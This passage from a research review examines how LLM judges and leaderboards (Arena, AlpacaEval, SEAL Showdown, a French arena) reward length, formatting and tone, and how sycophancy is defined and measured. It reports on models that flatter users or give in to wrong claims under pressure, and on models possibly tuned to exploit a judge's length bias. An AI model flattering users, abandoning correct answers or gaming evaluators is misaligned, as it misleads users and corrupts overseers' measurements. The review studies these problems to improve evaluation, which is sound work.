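Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the preferences to training data. All four reward models were trained on the collection whose annotators tended to choose lists. Those annotators also slightly favoured jargon, choosing it 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. On the controlled pairs, people mildly disliked the features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). This fits the idea that training amplifies small imbalances, but the researchers did not test it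 directly by training a reward model from scratch on balanced data.

They did retrain the existing reward models. They found training examples in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward model to prefer the original winner over the rewrite. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

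Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not been overrating either of these features compared with people, so the retraining overcorrected. The new examples make this likely because the feature appears only in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalise it when it should learn to ignore it. The method also requires access to a model's weights, which rules out most commercial judges.

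### Whether the rankings still track performance

Judges with such preferences could produce a leaderboard that measures little besides style. Feuer and colleagues argued this in 2024, using judges of the GPT-4 generation and Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions with a fixed baseline model, like AlpacaEval. They asked each judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Part of the style correlation could be a halo effect, if a judge that scores an answer highly for some other reason also raises its style score.

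Their next experiment avoids that difficulty. They took the answers of the model with the best score, damaged them in one way at a time and measured how far the score fell:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Blander wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison between sarcasm and falsehood was slightly uneven, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to make its sarcastic rewrites "obnoxious and irritating" throughout, whereas each false answer had only one altered fact. Even so, a judge that marked down rudeness so much more than error would be a bad choice for an honesty benchmark.

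Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests with known answers and groups them into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to measure what else changed when preference training raised a model's Arena-Hard score. In the most striking case, the Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 and safety rose from 43.9 to 48.9, but world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The change in instruction following was within the margin of error. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Arena, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which are both collections of tests with known answers. Eight models are too few to measure these correlations precisely.

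Recent evidence is more favourable for questions that have a right answer. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, used five such benchmarks, on subjects including school mathematics, graduate-level science and general facts. They removed any multiple-choice options. A judge without access to the solutions then compared two models' answers at a time and picked the one it was more confident was correct. They converted these choices into Bradley–Terry ratings and compared the resulting ranking with the models' actual accuracy. On four benchmarks, only 6–9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On the fifth, SimpleQA, 20% were, although the judge itself could answer only 4.9% of the questions correctly.

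Adjusting for length, headings, bold type and lists made little difference to the rankings. This is surprising because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose between them on correctness. One cue the judge used instead was repetition, which happens when a model fails to stop after its final answer. In an experiment on 500 pairs, adding repetition to an answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one of the two answers was correct, the effect was too small to detect. Models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate, so penalising repetition improved the ranking.

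These results do not overturn those of Feuer and colleagues, because the tasks were so different. Remeli and Hardt asked about correctness, on questions with one right answer, and did not test models tuned to please a judge. They leave open whether the agreement holds for open-ended tasks, which most behavioural benchmarks use. If two models both refuse to flatter the user, they do not differ in the target behaviour, and the judge may choose between them by register.

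### Telling the judge to ignore style

The easiest remedy would be to tell judges not to penalise informal writing. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested this in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote good answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each with grammatical errors, in informal language and with non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked all the versions out of ten.

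Informal essays still lost 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 and 0.90. Most penalties in mathematics and programming were close to zero, even for answers that used slang. Those answers may have been easy to mark fairly because a correct solution stays correct in any register. The essay penalties are harder to interpret, since a casual rewrite can blur an argument and a marker might reasonably count that as a loss of content.

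Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions of this kind fail, but their experiment shows only that the instruction did not remove the penalty. They never tested the same essays without the instruction, so it may have reduced the penalty considerably.

Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting but did not test it. Of the strategies the study tested, requiring the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown most consistently, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same prompt moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26, so reducing one bias may increase another. A combined strategy added marking criteria and swapped the order of the answers. It raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's preference for markdown also rose slightly, to +0.73.

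*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of warning judges about a bias. Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B had to pick the correct answer from a set that included attractive wrong ones. The standard prompt already asked them to focus on correctness and avoid bias. A second version named and explained the specific bias. In a third condition, called self-debiasing, the judge used the standard prompt, then checked its own verdict for the named bias and decided again. Each entry below gives the percentage of correct choices under the three conditions, in that order.

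| What might mislead the judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
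| Invented citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |

Warning the judges about length or formatting had almost no effect. Warning them about invented citations helped all three, and warning them about tone had mixed results. Self-debiasing improved every figure in the table, most of all Gemma's on length. Naming the bias seems to matter, since Claude's accuracy on length rose only from 94.0% to 94.8% when it checked its verdicts for "any systematic bias".

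The high starting figures for formatting do not conflict with the strong preferences that Soumik measured, because here one answer was right and the judge could choose it on that basis. But the formatting, confidence and citation sets always paired a polished wrong answer with a plain right one. A judge that had only learned to penalise polish would score perfectly on these sets, and would then underrate any model whose default register is polished. Yin and colleagues did not test the warnings on pairs with equal content, where such an overcorrection would appear as a negative bias score.

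## When register is mistaken for the behaviour under test

Whether a judge should ignore register depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a user writes that they clean the bathroom with bleach mixed with vinegar, and that it works better than anything in the shops. Two models give the same advice and differ only in register. One replies that it's easy to see why they tried this, but the mixture gives off chlorine gas, so they should stop and open a window. The other replies, "Stop. That makes chlorine gas. Open a window."

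An honesty test should give both models the same score, because both told the truth. Register is irrelevant to factual honesty, so any gap between the two scores is a distortion. (Confident wording is an exception. It can make a guess sound certain, so a test of how well a model conveys its own uncertainty has to take wording into account.)

An empathy test should favour the warm model, because acknowledging why someone did something is part of showing empathy in a written reply. Register is therefore part of what the test is meant to measure, but not all of it, since a warm reply that left out a warning about dangerous gas would not be kind.

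In a test of humour, register is the behaviour being tested. Both replies would score close to zero, and a correction that removed register would leave almost nothing to measure.

Sycophancy is harder to classify, because people use the word both for giving in to a user's mistaken view and for flattering the user. Register has no bearing on whether a model gives in, but it does affect flattery, since "That works" and "What a brilliant trick!" express the same approval with very different force. Neither reply about the bleach gives in or flatters, so a sycophancy test should pass both, but a judge who associates warmth with flattery might fail the warm one.

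*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that separates sycophancy from a friendly register. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less accurate, less independent or less complete. A warm or friendly tone does not by itself meet the second or third condition. The rule also covers replies without a factual error, such as one that leaves out alternatives the user should consider, so it can be applied to personal advice. However, annotators must then decide what a good answer would have included, and the initial trial covered only 48 items.

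### The Social Sycophancy Scale

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) studied what people perceive as sycophantic when a conversation has no right answer. They used earlier research and dictionary definitions to draw up 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour, and recruited samples of 291, 291 and 295 people online. Each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

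After the first study, the researchers kept 16 statements. The second study used conversations from chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's views. Factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, reduced the list to eight statements in three groups. In the third study, which used new participants and conversations, the three groups fitted the ratings significantly better than a single group. Each cell below gives the result of the second study, then the third.

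| Factor | What participants rated | Agreeable chatbot | Challenging chatbot | Correlation with trust | Correlation with perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supports the user's view, doesn't disagree, doesn't question assumptions | 4.46, 4.20 | 2.70, 3.01 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | Flatters excessively, seems eager to please, tries to get into the user's good graces | 3.82, 3.64 | 2.17, 2.37 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 |
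| Excitement | Is enthusiastic about the conversation, seems excited to engage | 3.93, 4.01 | 3.51, 3.61 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Participants disliked obsequious chatbots, trusted them less, thought less of their information and were less inclined to use them. Excitement had the opposite association with each of these measures. Uncritical agreement was associated with perceived empathy but had almost no relationship to trust. However, all the participants were reading somebody else's conversation, and flattery may be harder to notice when it is directed at you.

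Excitement is the closest of the three factors to pure register, and it was a poor indicator of how the chatbots had behaved. The agreeable chatbots scored only 0.4 points higher than the challenging ones on excitement, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 points higher on uncritical agreement.

The experiment used the same instructions to elicit agreement and flattery, so it may have produced some of the correlation between the factors. Rehani and colleagues suggest building chatbots that are high on one factor and low on the others, which would show whether it did. The agreement statements also do not take into account whether the user was right, so a chatbot that supports a sensible view without questioning it gets a high score for uncritical agreement.

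Rehani and colleagues also had three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three easily distinguished the agreeable chatbots from the challenging ones. But their ratings of excitement differed by 1.85 to 2.21 points between the two groups, roughly five times the gap people perceived, while the gaps on the other two factors grew much less. People rated only a small selection of the conversations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an automated judge that rates a chatbot as sycophantic will also inflate its enthusiasm score.

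### How a single score can reverse the order

The scale's overall score is the average of the eight ratings. Imagine two models that talk to users who are mistaken. One is enthusiastic and corrects them every time, and the other is dry and always gives in. Their ratings might look like this:

| Invented model | Uncritical agreement (3 statements) | Obsequiousness (3 statements) | Excitement (2 statements) | Overall |
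|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic, corrects the user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Dry, gives in | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |

A pass mark of 2.6 would pass the model that gives in and fail the one that corrects people. Enthusiasm alone could not cause this, because it adds at most one point to the overall score, while complete agreement adds one and a half. The order reverses because raters also mistook some of the enthusiasm for eagerness to please. In this example, an obsequiousness rating above 2.33 is enough to reverse it, and the challenging chatbots in the real experiments averaged 2.17 and 2.37 without any instruction to flatter. Publishing the three factors separately, as Rehani and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

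Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide a case in which measures close to register missed a large difference in behaviour. They gave GPT-5.4-mini sycophantic instructions, either to be supportive and disagree very gently ("soft") or to agree even at the expense of accuracy ("hard"). A judge model scored the replies on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy.

| Measure | Soft version | Hard version |
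|---|---|---|
| Affirms the user | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Avoids direct disagreement | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Sides with both parties to the same conflict | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Factual accuracy after repeated challenges | 44.7% | 8.7% |

The two versions are indistinguishable on affirmation and indirectness, partly because both score near the top of the range. But when a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the soft version ended up with the right answer five times as often. A sycophancy score built from the first two rows would be the same for both versions.

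### Praise without agreement

Separating agreement from flattery doesn't settle when a compliment is excessive. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that a model can disagree while praising the user lavishly, or agree without any praise. They also distinguish praise from validation, such as "I understand why you feel that way", which acknowledges a feeling without evaluating anything.

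Praise is excessive only in relation to what the user has done. Congratulating a five-year-old on a simple sum is normal, but congratulating an engineer on it is odd. In simplified form, the measure is

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\, P - W), \qquad W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big)$$

where $P$ is the praise in the reply and $W$ is the praise that the situation warrants. $V$ is the quality of the user's contribution, $E$ is the quality one would expect from that user, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps $W$ within limits. The full measure does this separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, and adds the three with different weights. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies as containing excessive praise or not, and the team fitted the remaining parameters to some of those labels.

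The measure ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one 91.9% of the time on held-out replies, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.4 as a judge and 76.3% for existing measures of social sycophancy. Adding up the praise regardless of context reached 85.1%. The labels are a matter of taste, however. The full measure's figure fell to 84.3% against labels from two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the method, though it remained well ahead of the alternatives.

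By this measure, the share of replies with excessive praise ranged from 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The share varied even more by topic. Claude's was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, so a benchmark's choice of topics could largely determine how much excessive praise it measures.

Praise also depended little on merit. Between the least and most deserving tenths of cases, the praise that GPT-5.4's users deserved rose about 200-fold, while the praise they received rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. This looks like a default register, but telling someone that a shallow argument is unusually nuanced also makes a false claim about the argument. A correction that treated all praise as tone would therefore remove some of the behaviour that a sycophancy test should catch.

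Agreement and praise can also be changed separately inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when a behaviour was present and when it was absent, then added the average difference back in while the model was answering. Strengthening either praise or agreement with false claims in this way hardly affected the other. The result held in three models, mostly on simple arithmetic and factual statements. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), Jain, Yost and Abdullah also reject a single mechanism, and propose that sycophancy arises from several combinations of personality traits. Their preliminary measurements, on smaller models, compare one overall internal pattern for sycophancy with the pattern for each trait, but do not yet test the combinations. The closest match is extraversion,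 perhaps because the examples mixed agreement with a lively tone.

### Asking for one style and getting another

Most people who want to change a model's manner can only do so by asking in words, which is less precise. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents for the adjectives that researchers put in their prompts, such as "friendly" and "expert". They then gave models one adjective at a time, as in "Please be friendly in your response". A judge model compared each answer with one written without the adjective and picked the one that showed more of a given trait, which could be the requested trait or any of the others.

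The study's first title came from the finding that concise answers seemed less expert, winning only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise. Those answers were much shorter than the neutral ones, and many judges reward length. The revised and retitled study therefore sets a target answer length for each user message, so that the styled and neutral answers are about equally long. It covers 13 adjectives, eight models and 200 opening messages, half of them requests to a chatbot and half everyday conversation.

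The side effects persisted. The 13 adjectives give 156 combinations of a requested trait and a different judged trait. A win rate of 50% would indicate no effect, but the win rates differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and by at least ten points in 59% of the combinations. Friendly answers often seemed less professional. With Gemma 4 31B in everyday conversation, they won 16% of comparisons on professionalism. Some effects were asymmetric. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful answers made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them less helpful.

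Asking one model for a friendly tone also changed the content of its answers. Cho and colleagues found that the friendly answers gained reassurance, offers of help and follow-up questions, as well as words like "wonderful" and "lovely".

Asking for both traits at once, as in "Please be friendly but professional", shifted the side effect by 28.5 points in the desired direction but weakened the requested trait by 13.5 points. Three methods that retrain the model or alter its internal activity weakened that trait by 21.9 to 26.9 points.

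All these figures are based on a judge model's impressions of first replies, and an answer that seems less expert may be just as accurate. GPT-5.5 agreed with the main judge on 76% of individual comparisons, and the overall patterns of their judgments had a correlation of 0.98. But two language models could share a stereotype, such as that friendly people are unprofessional, and Cho and colleagues did not check the models' judgments against human judgments.

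Other work shows that changing a model's manner can also change its behaviour. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used instructions to make answers warmer while keeping every fact the same, but the models trained to be warm still became less reliable and more sycophantic. If such a model does badly on a sycophancy test, the score may be right, in which case adjusting it for warmth would hide a real fault.

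An instruction about the format of the reply can change a model's sycophancy score. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) asked two small models multiple-choice questions, then objected to their answers by arguing for a wrong one. They placed an instruction to reply with a single letter either in the objection or in the original question. Moving it to the question made one model give in 19.0 percentage points more often and the other 7.8 points less often. The comparison used 36 questions, and the wording of the instruction differed slightly between the two positions, but the difference between the models was larger than chance would explain.

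Adding "answer in a neutral tone" to every prompt doesn't reliably isolate a model's usual behaviour, because the instruction may change that behaviour, and by different amounts in different models. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a more careful design, in which sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had the same instructions on tone and formatting and different instructions only on how to treat the user's views. The tone of the answers still needs measuring, because an instruction to agree may also make a chatbot's answers warmer.

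### One score or two

A reasonable objection to separating register from behaviour is that users encounter them together, and good advice doesn't help if it sounds so contemptuous that the user ignores it. On this view, a test should score the whole reply.

Naveed and Fain's experiment gives the objection some support. In it, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was the most reliable in separate tests, with 81.9% accuracy after repeated challenges, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Participants nonetheless rated it the least respectful (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the hard sycophant) and the least satisfying to talk to.

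A company that looked only at an overall rating would not know what to fix. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed tone and agreement together, so their results can't show whether participants minded the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. If the tone was the problem, a developer could make the model warmer and keep its accuracy, but if participants minded the disagreement itself, the model could please them only by giving in.

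Separate scores for behaviour and register keep the information that people who raise the objection want. A hospital and a games company can each weight the two scores to suit their users, but nobody can recover those scores from a published total.

Separate averages for warmth and correction may not show whether the two occur in the same replies. Suppose a model corrects mistaken users in half of its replies and is warm in half of them. It may be warm when it corrects people, which makes the correction easier to accept, or when it gives in, which makes a bad answer more appealing. Both averages are 50% in either case. To distinguish the two cases, a benchmark has to score both warmth and correction on each reply and report how often they occur together.

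## Correcting leaderboard scores for length and formatting

Voters on a public leaderboard usually judge each answer as a whole instead of scoring its warmth and accuracy separately. To remove the effect of register from the ranking, analysts usually use regression to estimate how much an answer gains from being longer or more heavily formatted, then recalculate the ratings without that gain. Anyone with the voting records can do this, because it needs no new votes or rewritten answers. Finding out whether the adjusted ranking is better than the original is much harder.

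### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In 2024, AlpacaEval's raw win rate was easy to raise by writing more. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what each model would have scored if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts on the 805 instructions:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

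The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term is the difference in strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, sd is the standard deviation of $\ell_m - \ell_b$, and $\phi$ is how much extra length helps this particular model with the judge. Because tanh flattens out, a model gains $0.76\phi$ when its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and only $0.96\phi$ when it is two standard deviations longer.

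In the instruction term, $d_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ allows difficulty to affect the two models differently. This term is unrelated to register, but it accounts for some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise.

If both answers were equally long, the length term would be zero. The corrected win rate is whatever the other two terms predict, averaged over the instructions:

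$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \times \operatorname*{mean}_x\; \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\big)$$

Suppose a model has a strength term of −0.4 and a $\phi$ of 1, and the instruction term is zero. On an instruction where its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76)$, or 59%. Without the length term, its chance is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model looked better than the baseline only because it wrote more.

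The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing the raw win rate by answer length would lose both properties.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. A score that measures content should hardly move. Each cell gives the raw win rate and then the corrected one, in percent:

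| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, a single sentence in the prompt moved the raw win rate by 41 points and the corrected one by 10. Mixtral's corrected score barely changed. The correction made less difference for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, whose scores varied by 14 and 15 points before correction and still by about 12 after it. Their raw scores were close to zero and could not fall much further, so comparing points slightly understates the correction's effect. The detailed prompt multiplied the older GPT-4's odds of winning by 2.9 before correction and 1.9 after it.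 Some of the remaining variation may also reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

The correction raised the June 2023 GPT-4 by 20 places. Commercial models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally gained, while open models that had been through preference training lost the most. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models may have been tuning them to the benchmark's bias toward longer answers.

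They also report that the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is evidence that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, had overvalued length compared with human voters. The increase can't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because Arena's voters like long answers too. It could also be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Style control on Arena

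In August 2024 the group that ran Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post in which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagined a terse model and a flowery one, calls the method *style control*. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature $f$, the regression uses the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

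$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, z_f\Big), \qquad z_f = \text{standardised}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Two answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by as many tokens as two answers of 20 and 40, but the ratio is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. Standardising then puts every feature on the same scale, so a coefficient $\gamma$ describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference. A single fit to all the votes estimates both the strengths and the coefficients, and the leaderboard shows the strengths.

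The coefficient for length was 0.249. Since $e^{0.249} = 1.28$, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% better odds of winning. Between two models of equal strength, the longer answer would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. Lists had the largest effect of the three, but would raise the win rate between equal models only from 50% to 50.8%.

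Those figures are small partly because the regression also includes length. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold type. Long answers contain more of both, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to formatting.

The effect on the ranking was considerable. In the published table, five models had shared sixth place, and style control spread them out:

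| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th overall, and from 14th to 7th on hard prompts. These results fitted a complaint LMSYS mentions in the post, that Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested. That is weak support for the adjustment, though, because people might have been less enthusiastic about one that moved the models the other way.

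*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025. On 26 August 2025, however, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its separate ranking of models that search the web, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat (*Leaderboard Changelog*). Arena has since extended the technique beyond style, according to the same page. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary conversations. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and any model from the same company as the one the user had already been talking to, so it added a feature to the regression for each bias. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for data analysis, also adjusts for the position of the two answers.

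### The same features with other voters

Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, runs the SEAL Showdown leaderboard inside its own chat application. Users occasionally see two replies, one from their current model and one from a rival, and pick the better one. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a strong association between length and winning. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

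Scale AI adjusts scores for length, the amount of formatting and how long the answer took to load. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. o3's answers looked plain partly because its API did not consistently return formatted text and Scale AI displayed whatever it received.

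Loading time differs from the other factors because models that reason before answering take longer, and the reasoning may improve the answer. Users preferred the slower answer, and Scale AI suggests that they may take a wait as a sign of deeper thought. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the adjustment removed credit it deserved.

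RSI Arena is smaller but covers a more unusual set of models. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same base model, which had learned to predict text but not to hold a conversation, and six days to turn it into an assistant. Visitors then compared the results with each other and with NVIDIA Instruct, the chat version that NVIDIA had made from the same base. Afterwards each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it, and a second round of voting followed. Both rounds used Arena's four style features, with coefficients estimated afresh (95% intervals in brackets):

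| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

With only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, most of these estimates are imprecise, and the apparent jump in the effect of length could be chance. The coefficient for lists, however, was at least seven times Arena's in both rounds, and neither interval includes Arena's value. The comparison is rough because a standard deviation represents different amounts of formatting on the two sites, but correcting these votes with Arena's published coefficients would have adjusted for the wrong features.

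Style control also removed NVIDIA Instruct's first-round lead over the best agent-made model, which GPT-6 Astra trained. NVIDIA Instruct had led by 1,182 points to 1,161, but after adjustment the two were level, at 1,094 and 1,095. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated agent-made models shrank from 365 points to 208.

### The French votes in detail

The French study by Zilinskas and colleagues is the most thorough test of this kind of correction so far. It covers 137,293 votes in which the user chose a winner and measures only the text on the screen when the user voted. Its main formatting analysis includes 116 models.

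Besides length and formatting, the study measures features of the language itself. The most important is variety of vocabulary, the share of different words within a moving window of 50. Counting within a window matters because any long text repeats more words than a short one. Each figure below is the change in the odds of winning for an answer one standard deviation higher than its rival on that feature, after allowing for which models were competing:

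| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Lists look like a clear advantage in the first column but have no detectable effect in the last. Headings, lists, bold type and length tend to occur together, so the regression has to divide one shared association among them, and the division depends on which other variables the analyst includes. The effects of bold type and varied vocabulary held up best, but both are small in an individual contest. The +16.8% for vocabulary means winning about 54% of the time against an equally strong model. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid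 describing varied vocabulary as rich language, because technical terms would also raise the measure.

Bold type mattered much less in longer conversations. About 89% of the votes came after a single question and answer, and in the full analysis bold type raised a response's odds of winning those votes by 15.8%. When the user had asked at least one follow-up before voting, it raised the odds by 3.1%. The effect of headers fell from 8.6% to 3.5%. The effects of length (10.9% to 7.7%) and variety of vocabulary (16.2% to 13.7%) fell too little to rule out chance.

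One explanation is that bold type helps readers who have little else to judge by, and counts for less once they have seen both models handle a correction. Zilinskas and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because users choose whether to continue a conversation and may do so because of the question or the quality of the first answers. Either way, most votes come from single exchanges, so an average coefficient will overcorrect for bold type in longer conversations.

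The effects of formatting also varied by subject and task. In separate analyses, bold type raised the odds by 64% in conversations about politics and government and by 15% in those about education. Code blocks helped when the user wanted code (+13.1%) and hurt when the user wanted a piece of writing (−6.1%), which probably explains why they seem to have no effect overall. These breakdowns are exploratory and rely on a keyword list to classify tasks, so the individual figures are uncertain.

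The full adjustment moved 36 models by ten places or more. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. How far a model moves depends a good deal on the version of the correction. Adjusting for formatting alone raised GPT-5.3 by only 18 places, from 45th to 27th. The live French leaderboard has its own adjustment for length and formatting, which on 27 July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

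Many people would find the corrected order, with GPT-5.3 at the top, more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this belief comes from earlier impressions and other tests, so it isn't independent confirmation. They looked for that in seven benchmarks that do not use votes. If presentation had been distorting the ranking, correcting for it should have brought the ranking closer to those benchmarks' results.

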